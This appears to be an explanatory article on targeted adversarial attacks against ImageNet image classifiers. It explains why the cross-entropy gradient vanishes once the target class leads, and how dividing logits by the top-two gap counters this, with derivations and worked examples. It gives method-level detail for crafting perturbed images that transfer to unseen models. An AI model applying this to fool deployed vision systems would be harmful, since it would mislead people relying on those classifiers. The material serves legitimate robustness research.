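# Vanishing cross-entropy gradients in targeted adversarial attacks, and rescaling logits by the top-two gap

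## What is a targeted attack, and what does its loss function do?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give it a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "sea lion" for a photograph of a pug. The attacker finds the change by optimisation, adjusting the pixels to reduce a loss function. This function turns the classifier's output into a single number that is high when the image is far from the chosen label. The usual loss is softmax cross-entropy. Its gradient nearly vanishes once the chosen class leads clearly, and from then on the attack hardly gets better at fooling other classifiers. To remedy this, Weng, Luo and colleagues, in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), proposed dividing all of the classifier's raw scores by the gap between the two largest before computing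 the loss.

### From pixels to a loss

Most of this research uses classifiers for ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 categories. Such a network ends in a layer that produces one raw score per class, the logit, written $z_i$ for class $i$. The earlier layers reduce an image $x$ to a vector of features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer computes

$$z_i = W_i^{\top}\phi(x) + b_i,$$

where the weights $W_i$ and the constant $b_i$ come from training. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

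$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Each $p_i$ depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator of $p_i$ by the same factor, so $p_i$ does not change.

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of one particular class. In a targeted attack that class is the target, written $t$:

$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

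Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 4 for "pug", 2 for "bulldog" and 0 for "sea lion". Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.016, so the cross-entropy for the target class, "sea lion", is about 4.1. If the attacker raises the "sea lion" logit to 5 without changing the other two, its probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.35. Lowering the logits of the non-target classes (every class other than $t$, including the true one) would also reduce the loss.

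Training a classifier uses the same function, with the true label in place of $t$, to adjust the weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

### Any wrong label, or one in particular

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an adversarial example as an input that someone has altered very slightly with the intention of making a classifier get it wrong. Under this definition, the classifier may still get an adversarial example right, because none of the usual methods guarantees success.

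An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, so the attacker raises the cross-entropy of the true class, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the output is $t$, so the attacker lowers the cross-entropy of $t$. Kurakin and colleagues added a targeted version because ImageNet contains many very similar classes, and an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. They targeted the class that the network considered least likely for the image, which can change the label from a dog to an aeroplane.

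Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the network under attack, so they build the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a different network whose weights they have, and then submit the image to the unseen model. The targeted transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that the unseen model classifies as $t$.

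White-box targeted attacks on undefended networks are close to a solved problem. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the basic targeted method almost always reaches the target class with enough iterations. The choice of loss makes a visible difference when adversarial examples have to transfer to a different network.

### One iteration of the sign method

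Nearly all the attacks in this literature build on an iterative sign method that Kurakin and colleagues introduced in their 2016 paper. It starts from the original image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats one update:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k, t)\big)\Big\}.$$

Each iteration begins with a forward pass, which gives the logits, the softmax probabilities and the loss $L$. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has one number for each colour value of each pixel, or 268,203 numbers for a 299 by 299 pixel image. A positive number means raising that colour value would raise the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each number and moves each colour value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. Finally, clipping pulls back any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value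 or outside the valid range of 0 to 255.

Suppose a colour value was 118 in the original photograph and is now 132, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\epsilon = 16$. The gradient there is −0.0004. Its sign is −1, so the update adds 2, just as it would for a gradient of −4, and the value becomes 134, which is the limit. If the next gradient is also negative, the update gives 136 and clipping returns it to 134.

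At these settings, a colour value reaches its maximum allowed change after eight steps in one direction. In a run of several hundred iterations, most iterations therefore change which values are raised and which are lowered.

An older technique, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. That step would be optimal if the loss were linear in the pixels, but the loss is not linear over such a distance. Iterating fixes this by recomputing the gradient along the way, but it also fits the image to the peculiarities of the surrogate. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, using untargeted attacks built on the network Inception-v3. The one-step images fooled its successor, Inception-v4, 28.2% of the time, and the iterated images only 22.8%.

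### Momentum, resizing and smoothing

The remedy in the paper by Dong and colleagues was momentum, a running total of past gradients that steadies the direction of travel. In its targeted form the update is

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_k, t)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_k, t)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})\big\},$$

with $g_0 = 0$. The factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and the usual choice of $\mu = 1$ means they do not fade at all. The denominator is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. After the division those absolute values sum to one, so every iteration contributes a vector of the same total size, however large or small the raw gradient was. Dong and colleagues added the division because they noticed that gradient sizes varied between iterations, and they remark that any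 other norm would do. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) puts it, the total accumulates directions and not raw values. With momentum, the rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 22.8% to 48.8%.

Two other techniques, random resizing and gradient smoothing, usually accompany momentum. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) randomly resizes and pads the image before some of the gradient computations, so that the perturbation cannot depend on the exact position of each pixel. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) blurs the gradient with a fixed kernel, which approximates averaging the gradients of many slightly shifted copies of the image with less computation.

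The three do not contribute equally. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tried each alone in targeted attacks and found that resizing produced substantial transfer, while momentum and smoothing barely helped. All three together worked best. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing does harm when the surrogate has been trained to be robust to attacks, but the standard test uses ordinary networks as surrogates.

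### The standard test

Zhao and colleagues gave that test its present form, and Weng and colleagues adopted it along with the published code. The images come from a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers wanted photographs that were not in any public dataset, so they gathered new ones, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The development set holds 1,000 of these images, each with an assigned target class.

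No colour value may change by more than 16 out of 255, the largest of the four limits in the competition. Each attack uses a step size of 2 and runs for up to 300 iterations with momentum, resizing and smoothing. The networks are ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. Each is used in turn as the surrogate, with the other three as unseen models, which gives twelve transfer rates per method. Weng and colleagues ran everything five times and reported averages.

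The 300 iterations are far more than the ten or so that untargeted attacks need to settle. Earlier targeted work had mostly stopped at 20 or fewer, and Zhao and colleagues showed that stopping this early could reverse a comparison between losses. In one of their tests, which used several surrogates at once, a rival loss beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 iterations but lost to it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

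*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on human viewers, avoids the image set, in part because some of the pictures carry watermarks or look altered. It also requires originals that the model under attack easily classifies correctly, because an original that the model already mislabels would count as a success for an untargeted attack without being changed. This problem affects targeted success rates less, since a mislabeled original counts as a targeted success only if the wrong label happens to be $t$.

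The set is still in general use. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use the same 1,000 images, limit of 16 and 300 iterations to benchmark more than a hundred attacks. But they shrink the images to 224 by 224 pixels, use a step of 1.6, and add newer architectures and several defences, so their figures are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

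### Why a chosen class is hard to hit on an unseen model

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones partly because fewer outputs count as success. With 1,000 classes, 999 outputs satisfy an untargeted attacker but only one satisfies a targeted attacker. In practice, the difference in difficulty also depends on how different networks divide the space of images.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, built adversarial versions of 100 images on one network and tried them on four others. Untargeted images fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair, but targeted images produced the target label only 0% to 4% of the time. Targeted images also rarely reached their target on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose models they knew nothing about. There, 57% of the targeted images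 built on VGG-16 drew labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% drew labels close to the target.

To see why, they took one photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that each network gave across a flat slice of image space around it. The region labelled "anemone fish" had nearly the same outline for all five networks. Outside that region the networks disagreed, and far from the photograph even three networks of the same ResNet family gave different labels. A change that moves the image out of its true class on one network will therefore usually do so on another, but the new label depends on the network. No network showed more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the slice, so most targets could not be reached within it. This is only one slice through one image, but a broader measurement in the same paper supports the finding. For most images, the gradients of different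 networks were almost at right angles, so the steepest direction towards a target on the surrogate gives almost no information about the steepest direction on the unseen model.

For a while, researchers considered this nearly settled. In the 2017 competition, the best untargeted entry scored 0.78 out of 1 and the best targeted entry scored 0.40. According to the competition report, the winning team saw no targeted transfer at all and aimed its targeted attack at networks that defenders were likely to be using. Dong and colleagues, members of that team, cited Liu's results and called targeted transfer from a single ImageNet surrogate impossible.

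Zhao and colleagues got substantial targeted transfer from single surrogates, which had been called impossible, using only resizing, a simpler loss and more iterations. Success still depended heavily on the choice of target. Cross-entropy attacks succeeded 89.9% of the time when they aimed at the class that the network already ranked second for the image, but 25.1% of the time when they aimed at the class ranked last. The researchers also ran attacks that started from random noise, with no limit on the size of the change, and the resulting images showed recognisable traces of the target class. They concluded that a targeted attack transfers when it adds features of the target that many networks have learned, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by disrupting patterns that people do not notice.

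In Liu's maps for a targeted image built on four networks at once, the fifth network, ResNet-101, also has a region that it labels as the target. This region has nearly the same centre as those of the other four networks but is much smaller. An image that has only just crossed into the target region on the surrogates would probably miss it, and one pushed deep inside has a better chance of landing in it. The attacker therefore has reason to keep going long after the surrogate outputs $t$, which is when the cross-entropy gradient shrinks.

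## Why does the cross-entropy gradient shrink once the target class leads?

The cross-entropy gradient is the product of a direction and $1-p_t$, the total probability that the softmax assigns to the non-target classes. Once the target leads, $1-p_t$ shrinks almost exponentially as the lead grows. The direction, which determines how the features of the image should change, does not shrink with it.

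### From the logits to the pixels

The cross-entropy for the target is $L = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to a logit $z_i$ gives $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. The term $-z_t$ adds $-1$ for the target's logit and nothing for the others, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq t).$$

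The attack moves against the gradient, so it pushes the target's logit up with strength $1-p_t$ and every other logit $i$ down with strength $p_i$. The downward pushes add up to the upward one, because the non-target probabilities sum to $1-p_t$.

In the earlier example, with logits of 4 for "pug", 2 for "bulldog" and 0 for the target "sea lion", the gradient is 0.867, 0.117 and −0.984. Raising the "sea lion" logit to 5 changes the gradient to 0.260, 0.035 and −0.295. All three numbers shrink by the same factor of about 3.3, so the gradient still points the same way.

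An attacker cannot set logits directly, so the gradient has to travel back through the network. Its first stop is the feature vector $\phi$, from which the last layer computes each logit as $W_i^{\top}\phi + b_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = (p_t-1)\,W_t + \sum_{i\neq t} p_i W_i = -(1-p_t)\Big(W_t - \sum_{i\neq t} q_i W_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}.$$

The weights $q_i$ are positive and sum to one, so the bracket is the target's weight vector minus a weighted average of the other classes' weight vectors. Weng and colleagues write the same gradient as a sum of terms $-p_i(W_t - W_i)$, one for each rival, and note that each term shrinks as its $p_i$ approaches zero. Pulling out the common factor shows that the terms shrink together.

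The softmax denominators cancel in $q_i$, which leaves

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\neq t} e^{z_j}}.$$

This is a softmax over the non-target classes alone, so it does not depend on $z_t$. If the target's logit grows while the other logits stay fixed, the bracket keeps the same length and direction. The bracket could be zero only if the target's weight vector equalled the weighted average of the others. Ignoring the constants $b_i$, the target's logit would then be a weighted average of the other logits, so the target could not lead.

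Backpropagation then multiplies the gradient at the features by the derivatives of $\phi$ to get the gradient at the pixels. This multiplication is linear, so the factor $1-p_t$ scales the gradient of every colour value in the image equally.

### How fast the factor falls

Let $m$ be the top-two gap, the largest logit minus the second largest. With only two classes and the target in the lead,

$$1-p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

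Weng and colleagues use this two-class case to illustrate saturation, the state in which $p_t$ is so close to one that the gradient is close to zero. They place its beginning at a gap of about 6. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and more rivals leave more probability outside the target. The extreme case is 999 rivals with equal logits, for which

$$1-p_t = \frac{999}{999+e^{m}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,m-\ln 999}}.$$

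This is the two-class curve moved along by $\ln 999$, or about 6.9 logits.

| Top-two gap $m$ | $1-p_t$ with one rival | $1-p_t$ with 999 equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000002 |

A large number of classes delays saturation but does not prevent it. Once saturation begins, each one-unit increase in the target logit's lead divides the factor by about 2.7, just as with two classes.

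The delay reaches 6.9 only if all the rivals have equal logits. Otherwise, for the same top-two gap, some rivals are further behind and contribute less. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, use a ten-class example in which the target has a logit of 4.5, the runner-up 2.8 and the rest between 1.5 and −2.5, so the top-two gap is 1.7. With the runner-up as the only rival, the factor would be 0.15, and the eight weaker classes raise it to 0.25. That is a delay of 0.6 logits, compared with 2.2 if all nine rivals had equal logits.

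The loss approaches zero along with its gradient. When $1-p_t$ is small, $-\log p_t$ is almost equal to it, so at a gap of 10 with one rival the loss is about 0.000045. Widening the gap from 10 to 100 cannot reduce the loss by more than that. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which is about training rather than attacks, proves more generally that cross-entropy approaches its lower bound of zero only as the margins of the correct class go to infinity.

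In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy gradient is never zero and still points towards a larger lead for the target class, although a computer will eventually round it to zero. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) calls the shrinking gradient a mathematical limit of the loss and concludes that an image whose cross-entropy is near zero cannot be optimised further, which is too strong if taken literally.

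Progress becomes very slow for any method whose steps are proportional to the gradient. When the gap $m$ is large, each step widens it by an amount roughly proportional to $e^{-m}$, so $e^{m}$ grows in proportion to the number of steps and $m$ grows only with the logarithm of that number. Doubling the length of a long run would add about 0.7 logits to the gap.

### A worked example with four classes

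Take a classifier with four classes and an attack that has already brought the logits to

$$z = (12,\ 4,\ 2,\ 0),$$

with the first class as the target. The top-two gap is 8. Measured against the target, the other classes have weights of $e^{-8}$, $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-12}$, or about 0.000335, 0.000045 and 0.000006. Together they come to 0.000387. The softmax therefore gives the target a probability of about 0.99961, and

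$$1-p_t \approx 0.00039.$$

The gradient with respect to the four logits is about

$$(-0.000387,\ 0.000335,\ 0.000045,\ 0.000006).$$

The factor was 0.54 when the target and the runner-up both had a logit of 4. Now that the target leads by 8, with a logit of 12, the factor is about 1,400 times smaller. If the target's logit rose by another 10, to 22, the factor would drop to about 0.000000018.

Dividing the three non-target entries by 0.000387 gives $q$ values of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. These are the softmax probabilities of the logits 4, 2 and 0 on their own, and they would be the same with a target logit of 4, 12 or 22. The direction at the feature layer is then

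$$W_1 - (0.867\,W_2 + 0.117\,W_3 + 0.016\,W_4).$$

Here the attack is still being told, at very low volume, to move towards the target and mostly away from the runner-up.

### How the problem came to light

The shrinking factor is useful in training because the network has little left to learn from an example it already classifies correctly with high confidence, so that example should stop influencing the weights. Targeted attacks adopted the same loss. The small gradient didn't matter to attackers who only wanted to fool the surrogate, because they had already succeeded by the time it shrank. It became a problem when researchers wanted the images to transfer to other models.

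In 2020, Li, Deng and colleagues identified the vanishing gradient as a cause of poor targeted transfer in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*. They derived the gradient as $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other class, and noted that it shrinks towards zero as the attack goes on. They were mainly concerned with how this affects momentum. If new gradients are tiny, old ones dominate the running total and successive perturbations become nearly identical, an effect they named "noise curing".

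The usual momentum method rescales every gradient to the same total size, but Li and colleagues objected that this gives weak gradients the same influence as strong ones. Averaging over 20-iteration attacks on ten images, they also found that successive perturbations still pointed in very similar directions over the last few iterations. This is weak evidence for noise curing, because ten images is a small sample and a running total of equal-sized contributions changes direction more slowly as it grows, whatever the loss. The derivation of the gradient does not depend on this measurement, and later work kept the derivation. Li and colleagues proposed a different loss, based on a distance that grows steeply near the target.

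Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients of two losses with respect to the target's logit, $z_t$. The cross-entropy gradient is $-1+p_t$. The logit loss is $-z_t$, so its gradient is $-1$ at every iteration, however confident the surrogate has become. They then followed both losses on 100 images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The cross-entropy quickly approached zero, whereas the logit loss kept falling and the target's logit ended very high.

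Most of the difference in transfer between cross-entropy and the logit loss appears after the first 20 iterations. For images built on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, the transfer rates at 20 iterations were 26.9% with cross-entropy and 29.3% with the logit loss. After 300 iterations, they were 42.6% and 72.5%.

### The margin during a real attack

The formulas predict that cross-entropy should stop widening the target's lead at some point, but not where. To find that point, Weng and colleagues used 50 random adversarial examples built on ResNet-50 with the standard test's settings. At each iteration they recorded the logits of the target and of the two highest non-target classes, averaged over the examples. They also recorded a margin, the target's average lead over the 20 highest non-target classes, which is a broader measure than the top-two gap.

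Under cross-entropy, all the recorded logits and the margin rose rapidly in the first few iterations. The margin then levelled off near 10 and stayed about the same while the logits of the target and its rivals fell together. Li and colleagues' loss produced the same pattern slightly later. Under the logit loss, the target's logit and the margin kept growing throughout the run. In Weng and colleagues' plots, the logits reach at most about 30 under cross-entropy and about 175 under the logit loss.

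The loss does not change when all the logits drop by the same amount. Once the target leads, nothing in the loss keeps its logit high, so it can fall with the others even though the attack is meant to raise it.

The plateau also gives a rough idea of how small the gradient becomes in practice. The runner-up is the closest of the 20 rivals, so the top-two gap can be no larger than the average margin of about 10. With 20 rivals an average of 10 logits behind, $1-p_t$ is at least about $20e^{-10}$, or 0.0009. This factor is close to one at the start of the attack, so the reduction is severe, but in these runs the attack stalled well before the factor fell to the 2 in a billion expected at a gap of 20. The sign method also discards the gradient's overall size, so the small factor cannot fully explain the stall.

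Gains in transfer also slowed. In the same study, the transfer rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 under cross-entropy was 17.4% after 20 iterations, 27.6% after 100 and 29.1% after 300. Under the logit loss, it was 23.8%, 55.0% and 62.4%. Weng and colleagues conclude that a growing margin improves transfer. The comparison is consistent with this but does not isolate the effect of the margin, because the two losses also push the image in different directions. The logit loss has no term that lowers the logits of competing classes, and in these runs it also raised them considerably.

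### Untargeted attacks start where targeted attacks end

An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class, $-\log p_y$. The derivatives have the same form as before, so the attack lowers the true class's logit with strength $1-p_y$ and raises every other logit with strength $p_i$. But now $p_y$ shrinks as the attack succeeds, so the factor $1-p_y$ moves closer to one.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, give an example with three classes and logits of 1, 0.2 and −1.2, where the first class is the true one. The softmax probabilities are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and the gradient is −0.36, 0.29 and 0.07. If the attack continues until the first and third logits have swapped values, the true class's probability falls to 0.07 and the gradient on its logit grows in magnitude from 0.36 to 0.93. The loss, $-\log p_y$,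 also has no upper bound.

An untargeted attack is instead weak at the start, when the model is confident and correct. *TsallisPGD* (2026) describes the consequence for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image and the attacker tries to change as many labels as possible. The gradient concentrates on pixels where the true label already has a low probability, so the attack struggles to change pixels that the model labels confidently.

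*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists the vanishing gradient among the challenges unique to targeted attacks. The derivation by Yu and colleagues suggests more narrowly that only the targeted attack's gradient shrinks as the attack progresses. They split the gradient into differences between logits adjacent in rank. The gap between the top two logits is multiplied by one minus the top class's probability, both in a targeted attack that has succeeded and in an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded. This factor therefore shrinks the gradient late in a targeted attack and early in an untargeted one. If the untargeted attack gets past this weak start, its gradient grows as it progresses.

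## What changes when logits are divided by the gap between the top two?

Weng and colleagues found that the target's lead stops growing under cross-entropy, and they address this by dividing the logits before the softmax. Suppose an attack stalls when the lead entering the softmax reaches 10. If the attacker first divides every logit by 5, the attack should not stall until the real lead reaches 50. A fixed divisor, called a temperature, still leaves a point at which the attack stalls, and the best value differs between surrogate models. Margin-based calibration instead divides by the gap between the top two logits. This divisor grows with the target's lead, so the lead entering the softmax is always exactly 1.

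### One iteration

Weng and colleagues define the rescaled logits as

$$\tilde z_i = \frac{z_i}{m}, \qquad m = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest logits. The softmax and the cross-entropy then take the rescaled logits as their input:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/m}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/m}}, \qquad \tilde L = -\log \tilde p_t.$$

Each iteration starts with the usual forward pass through the surrogate. The attacker then subtracts the second-largest logit from the largest and divides all the logits by the difference, $m$. The rest of the iteration is the same as in the ordinary attack, and the next iteration computes a new $m$ from the new logits. The extra computation is negligible compared with a forward pass.

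In the earlier example, the logits are $z = (12, 4, 2, 0)$ and the first class is the target, so $m$ is 8. Dividing by $m$ gives logits of 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which lowers the target's softmax probability from 0.99961 to about 0.533. The classifier still outputs the target, since dividing by a positive number does not change which logit is largest.

The rescaled probabilities also do not depend on the overall scale of the logits. If another network produced logits ten times as large for the same image, $m$ would be ten times as large too, and the two factors would cancel. Logit scales vary this much in practice. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) arrives at the same formula for testing defended classifiers and plots the top-two gaps of three such networks. The gaps were below 1 for one network, no more than 10 for another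 and mostly in the thousands for the third.

Yu and Xu write the rescaled logits as $a z_i/m$, where the constant $a$ sets the rescaled lead. They chose a value of about 1 because it worked best in their experiments. Weng and colleagues present the method as having no extra parameter to tune, though strictly speaking it has this one, with a value of 1.

### Why the target's probability stays below 0.731

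Once the target leads, $m$ is its lead over the runner-up, $z_t - z_r$. The rescaled lead is therefore $(z_t - z_r)/m = 1$, whether the real lead is half a logit or 50 logits. Dividing the numerator and denominator of $\tilde p_t$ by $e^{z_t/m}$ gives

$$\tilde p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1} + \sum_{i \neq t,r} e^{-(z_t - z_i)/m}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.731.$$

With two classes the sum is empty, and the target's probability is exactly 0.731 whatever the gap. Each further class adds a positive term to the denominator, so with three or more classes the probability is below this ceiling. It comes close only if the remaining classes trail the target by many gaps. In the example they trail it by 10 and 12 logits, or only 1.25 and 1.5 gaps, so the probability is 0.533.

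The ceiling removes the cause of saturation. The factor $1-p_t$ becomes $1-\tilde p_t$, which can never fall below 0.269.

### The size of the new gradient

Dividing the logits by $m$ also divides the gradient by $m$. If $m$ counts as a constant during differentiation, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial z_t} = -\frac{1-\tilde p_t}{m}, \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\tilde p_i}{m} \quad (i \neq t).$$

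Once the target leads, the upward push on its logit is between $0.269/m$ and $1/m$, so it still shrinks as the lead grows, but only in rough proportion to $1/m$.

In the example, the push is $0.467/8$, or about 0.058, which is roughly 150 times the 0.000387 that ordinary cross-entropy gives. If the target's logit rises by another 10, to 22, the gap becomes 18. The ordinary gradient then shrinks by a factor of 22,000, while the rescaled one roughly halves, to 0.028.

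The next table compares the push on the target's logit in the two extreme cases from the previous section, a single rival and 999 rivals with equal logits.

| Top-two gap $m$ | One rival, ordinary | One rival, rescaled | 999 equal rivals, ordinary | 999 equal rivals, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 2.7 | 0.999 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
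| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.013 | 0.000002 | 0.050 |

At a gap of 1 the two losses are equal, because dividing by 1 changes nothing. At larger gaps, the rescaled gradient is not always larger. With 999 rival classes that have equal logits and a gap of 6, ordinary cross-entropy has not yet saturated, and its gradient is about four times the rescaled one. The rescaled gradient becomes larger at a gap of about 9. Real classifiers fall somewhere between the two cases.

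With this slower decline, a method whose steps are proportional to the gradient would widen the gap $m$ by an amount roughly proportional to $1/m$ at each step, so $m^2$ would grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Doubling the length of a long run would multiply the gap by about 1.4, whereas under ordinary cross-entropy it would add only about 0.7 to the gap.

A rescaled lead of 1 does not give the largest gradient. With the constant $a$, the push on the target's logit is $a(1-\tilde p_t)/m$. Raising $a$ increases the factor in front but also raises $\tilde p_t$, so the push is largest at an intermediate value of $a$. Yu and colleagues derive the condition for this value and argue that attackers should recompute it at every iteration, because it depends on the logits. It has to be found numerically, since the quantities in their formula also depend on $a$.

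The best value of $a$ is about 1.28 for two classes and about 1.34 for the four-class example, which would make the gradient only 4% to 6% larger than with $a = 1$. With 999 equal rivals, the best value is about 5.4 and the gradient would be more than four times as large. They wanted a larger gradient because rounding errors then matter less in proportion. They tested the idea only on untargeted attacks, so it is unknown whether it would help a targeted one.

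### Why the gap has to count as a constant

The gap $m$ is computed from the logits, which depend on the pixels, so automatic differentiation will differentiate through $m$ as well. The method works only if the programmer prevents this with a stop-gradient (also called detaching), which makes the software treat $m$ as a constant.

With two classes, once the target has the larger logit, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.313, whatever the logits' exact values. The gradient is then zero, so the attack would stop there. This is worse than saturation, which leaves a small gradient pointing the right way.

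With more than two classes, the loss depends only on how far each rival trails the target, measured in top-two gaps, and it can fall even when the target's lead shrinks. For example, if there are three classes and the two rivals are 4 and 8 logits behind the target, they trail by 1 and 2 gaps, and the loss is 0.408. If the runner-up then gains 2 logits, the rivals are 2 and 8 logits behind, or 1 and 4 gaps. The loss falls to 0.327, although the target's lead has halved.

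The derivative shows that the three-class case is no accident. Without a stop-gradient, and with the target in the lead,

$$\frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial z_t} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \neq t,r} \tilde p_i\left(\frac{z_t - z_i}{m} - 1\right).$$

Every class in this sum is at least one gap behind the target, so no term is negative. The attack moves against the gradient, which means it would push the target's logit down, or at best leave it alone. In the four-class example, the gradients with respect to the logits are

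$$(-0.058,\ 0.024,\ 0.019,\ 0.015)$$

with the stop-gradient and

$$(0.012,\ -0.046,\ 0.019,\ 0.015)$$

without it. The second attack lowers the target and raises the runner-up.

Yu and Xu detach the gap in their definition, and Yu and colleagues keep it detached, explaining that the scale factor has to stay constant during the computation. Weng and colleagues' equation does not include a stop-gradient, and it is unclear whether their released code uses one.

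The paper's results suggest that its implementation treated the gap as a constant when computing gradients. In its plots, the logits climb to roughly 160 under margin-based calibration, but to at most about 30 under ordinary cross-entropy. The paper also notes that the method's gradient directions are very similar to those of a fixed temperature, as they would be with a detached gap. However, someone working only from the printed equation could easily implement the self-defeating version, in which gradients also flow through the gap.

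### Before the target leads

At the start of an attack, the two largest logits usually both belong to non-target classes, such as "pug" and "bulldog" when the target is "sea lion". The formula then divides by the gap between those two logits, which doesn't depend on the target's logit.

The gradient does not vanish in this phase. A target in second place is exactly one gap below the top logit, so its rescaled probability is at most $1/(1+e)$, or 0.269, and a lower-ranked target has less. The gradient on the target's logit is therefore at least $0.731/m$ in magnitude. The ordinary cross-entropy gradient does not vanish here either, because $1-p_t$ is at least one half until the target leads.

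The division does change which classes the attack pushes down. Take the same logits, $(12, 4, 2, 0)$, but let the last class be the target. Ordinary cross-entropy raises the target with strength 1.0 and directs almost all of the downward push at the first class, which is the main obstacle. After the division, the gradient is

$$(0.067,\ 0.024,\ 0.019,\ -0.110).$$

Only 60% of the downward push goes to the leading class, and the other 40% goes to two classes already far behind it. So when the classifier is confident about the original image, dividing by the gap makes the early phase of the attack less focused on the leading class.

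Yu and colleagues treat this phase separately and in effect stop using the top-two gap. They find that a larger scale factor keeps reducing the relative rounding error until the target's exponential becomes too small for the computer to represent. Their rule therefore usually scales the logits so that the target's logit is about 103 below the largest, the limit for standard 32-bit numbers. In the example, this would multiply the logits by 8.6, whereas margin-based calibration divides them by 8.

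Weng and colleagues note that the target takes the lead after a few iterations, so the early phase should usually be a short part of a 300-iteration run. It may last longer for targets that the surrogate initially ranks low, and margin-based calibration does much worse on such targets. In one of their tests, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the unseen model, the transfer rate for targets initially ranked second was 87.4% with margin-based calibration and 91.3% with a fixed temperature of 5. For targets initially ranked last, the rates were 23.0% and 58.8%, compared with 7.0% for ordinary cross-entropy.

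They report this weakness without explaining it. A less focused early phase could contribute, but it would have to last much of the run, or do lasting damage, to account for a difference of 36 percentage points. Their measurements do not separate the iterations before the target class has the largest logit from those after.

### Near ties

Before the target can become the top class, its logit must equal the leading class's logit, and at that point the gap $m$ is zero. Dividing by a gap smaller than 1 enlarges the logits, so near a tie the method sharpens the probabilities instead of softening them.

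Suppose the logits are $(4.1, 4, 2, 0)$ and the first class is the target. The gap $m$ is 0.1, so the division multiplies every logit by 10. The target and the runner-up get probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The third class, which has 6% under the ordinary softmax, gets less than one part in a billion. As $m$ approaches zero, the scale factor $1/m$ grows without limit and the combined probability of the top two classes approaches 1. At an exact tie, the printed equation divides by zero, which adding a small constant to $m$ would prevent.

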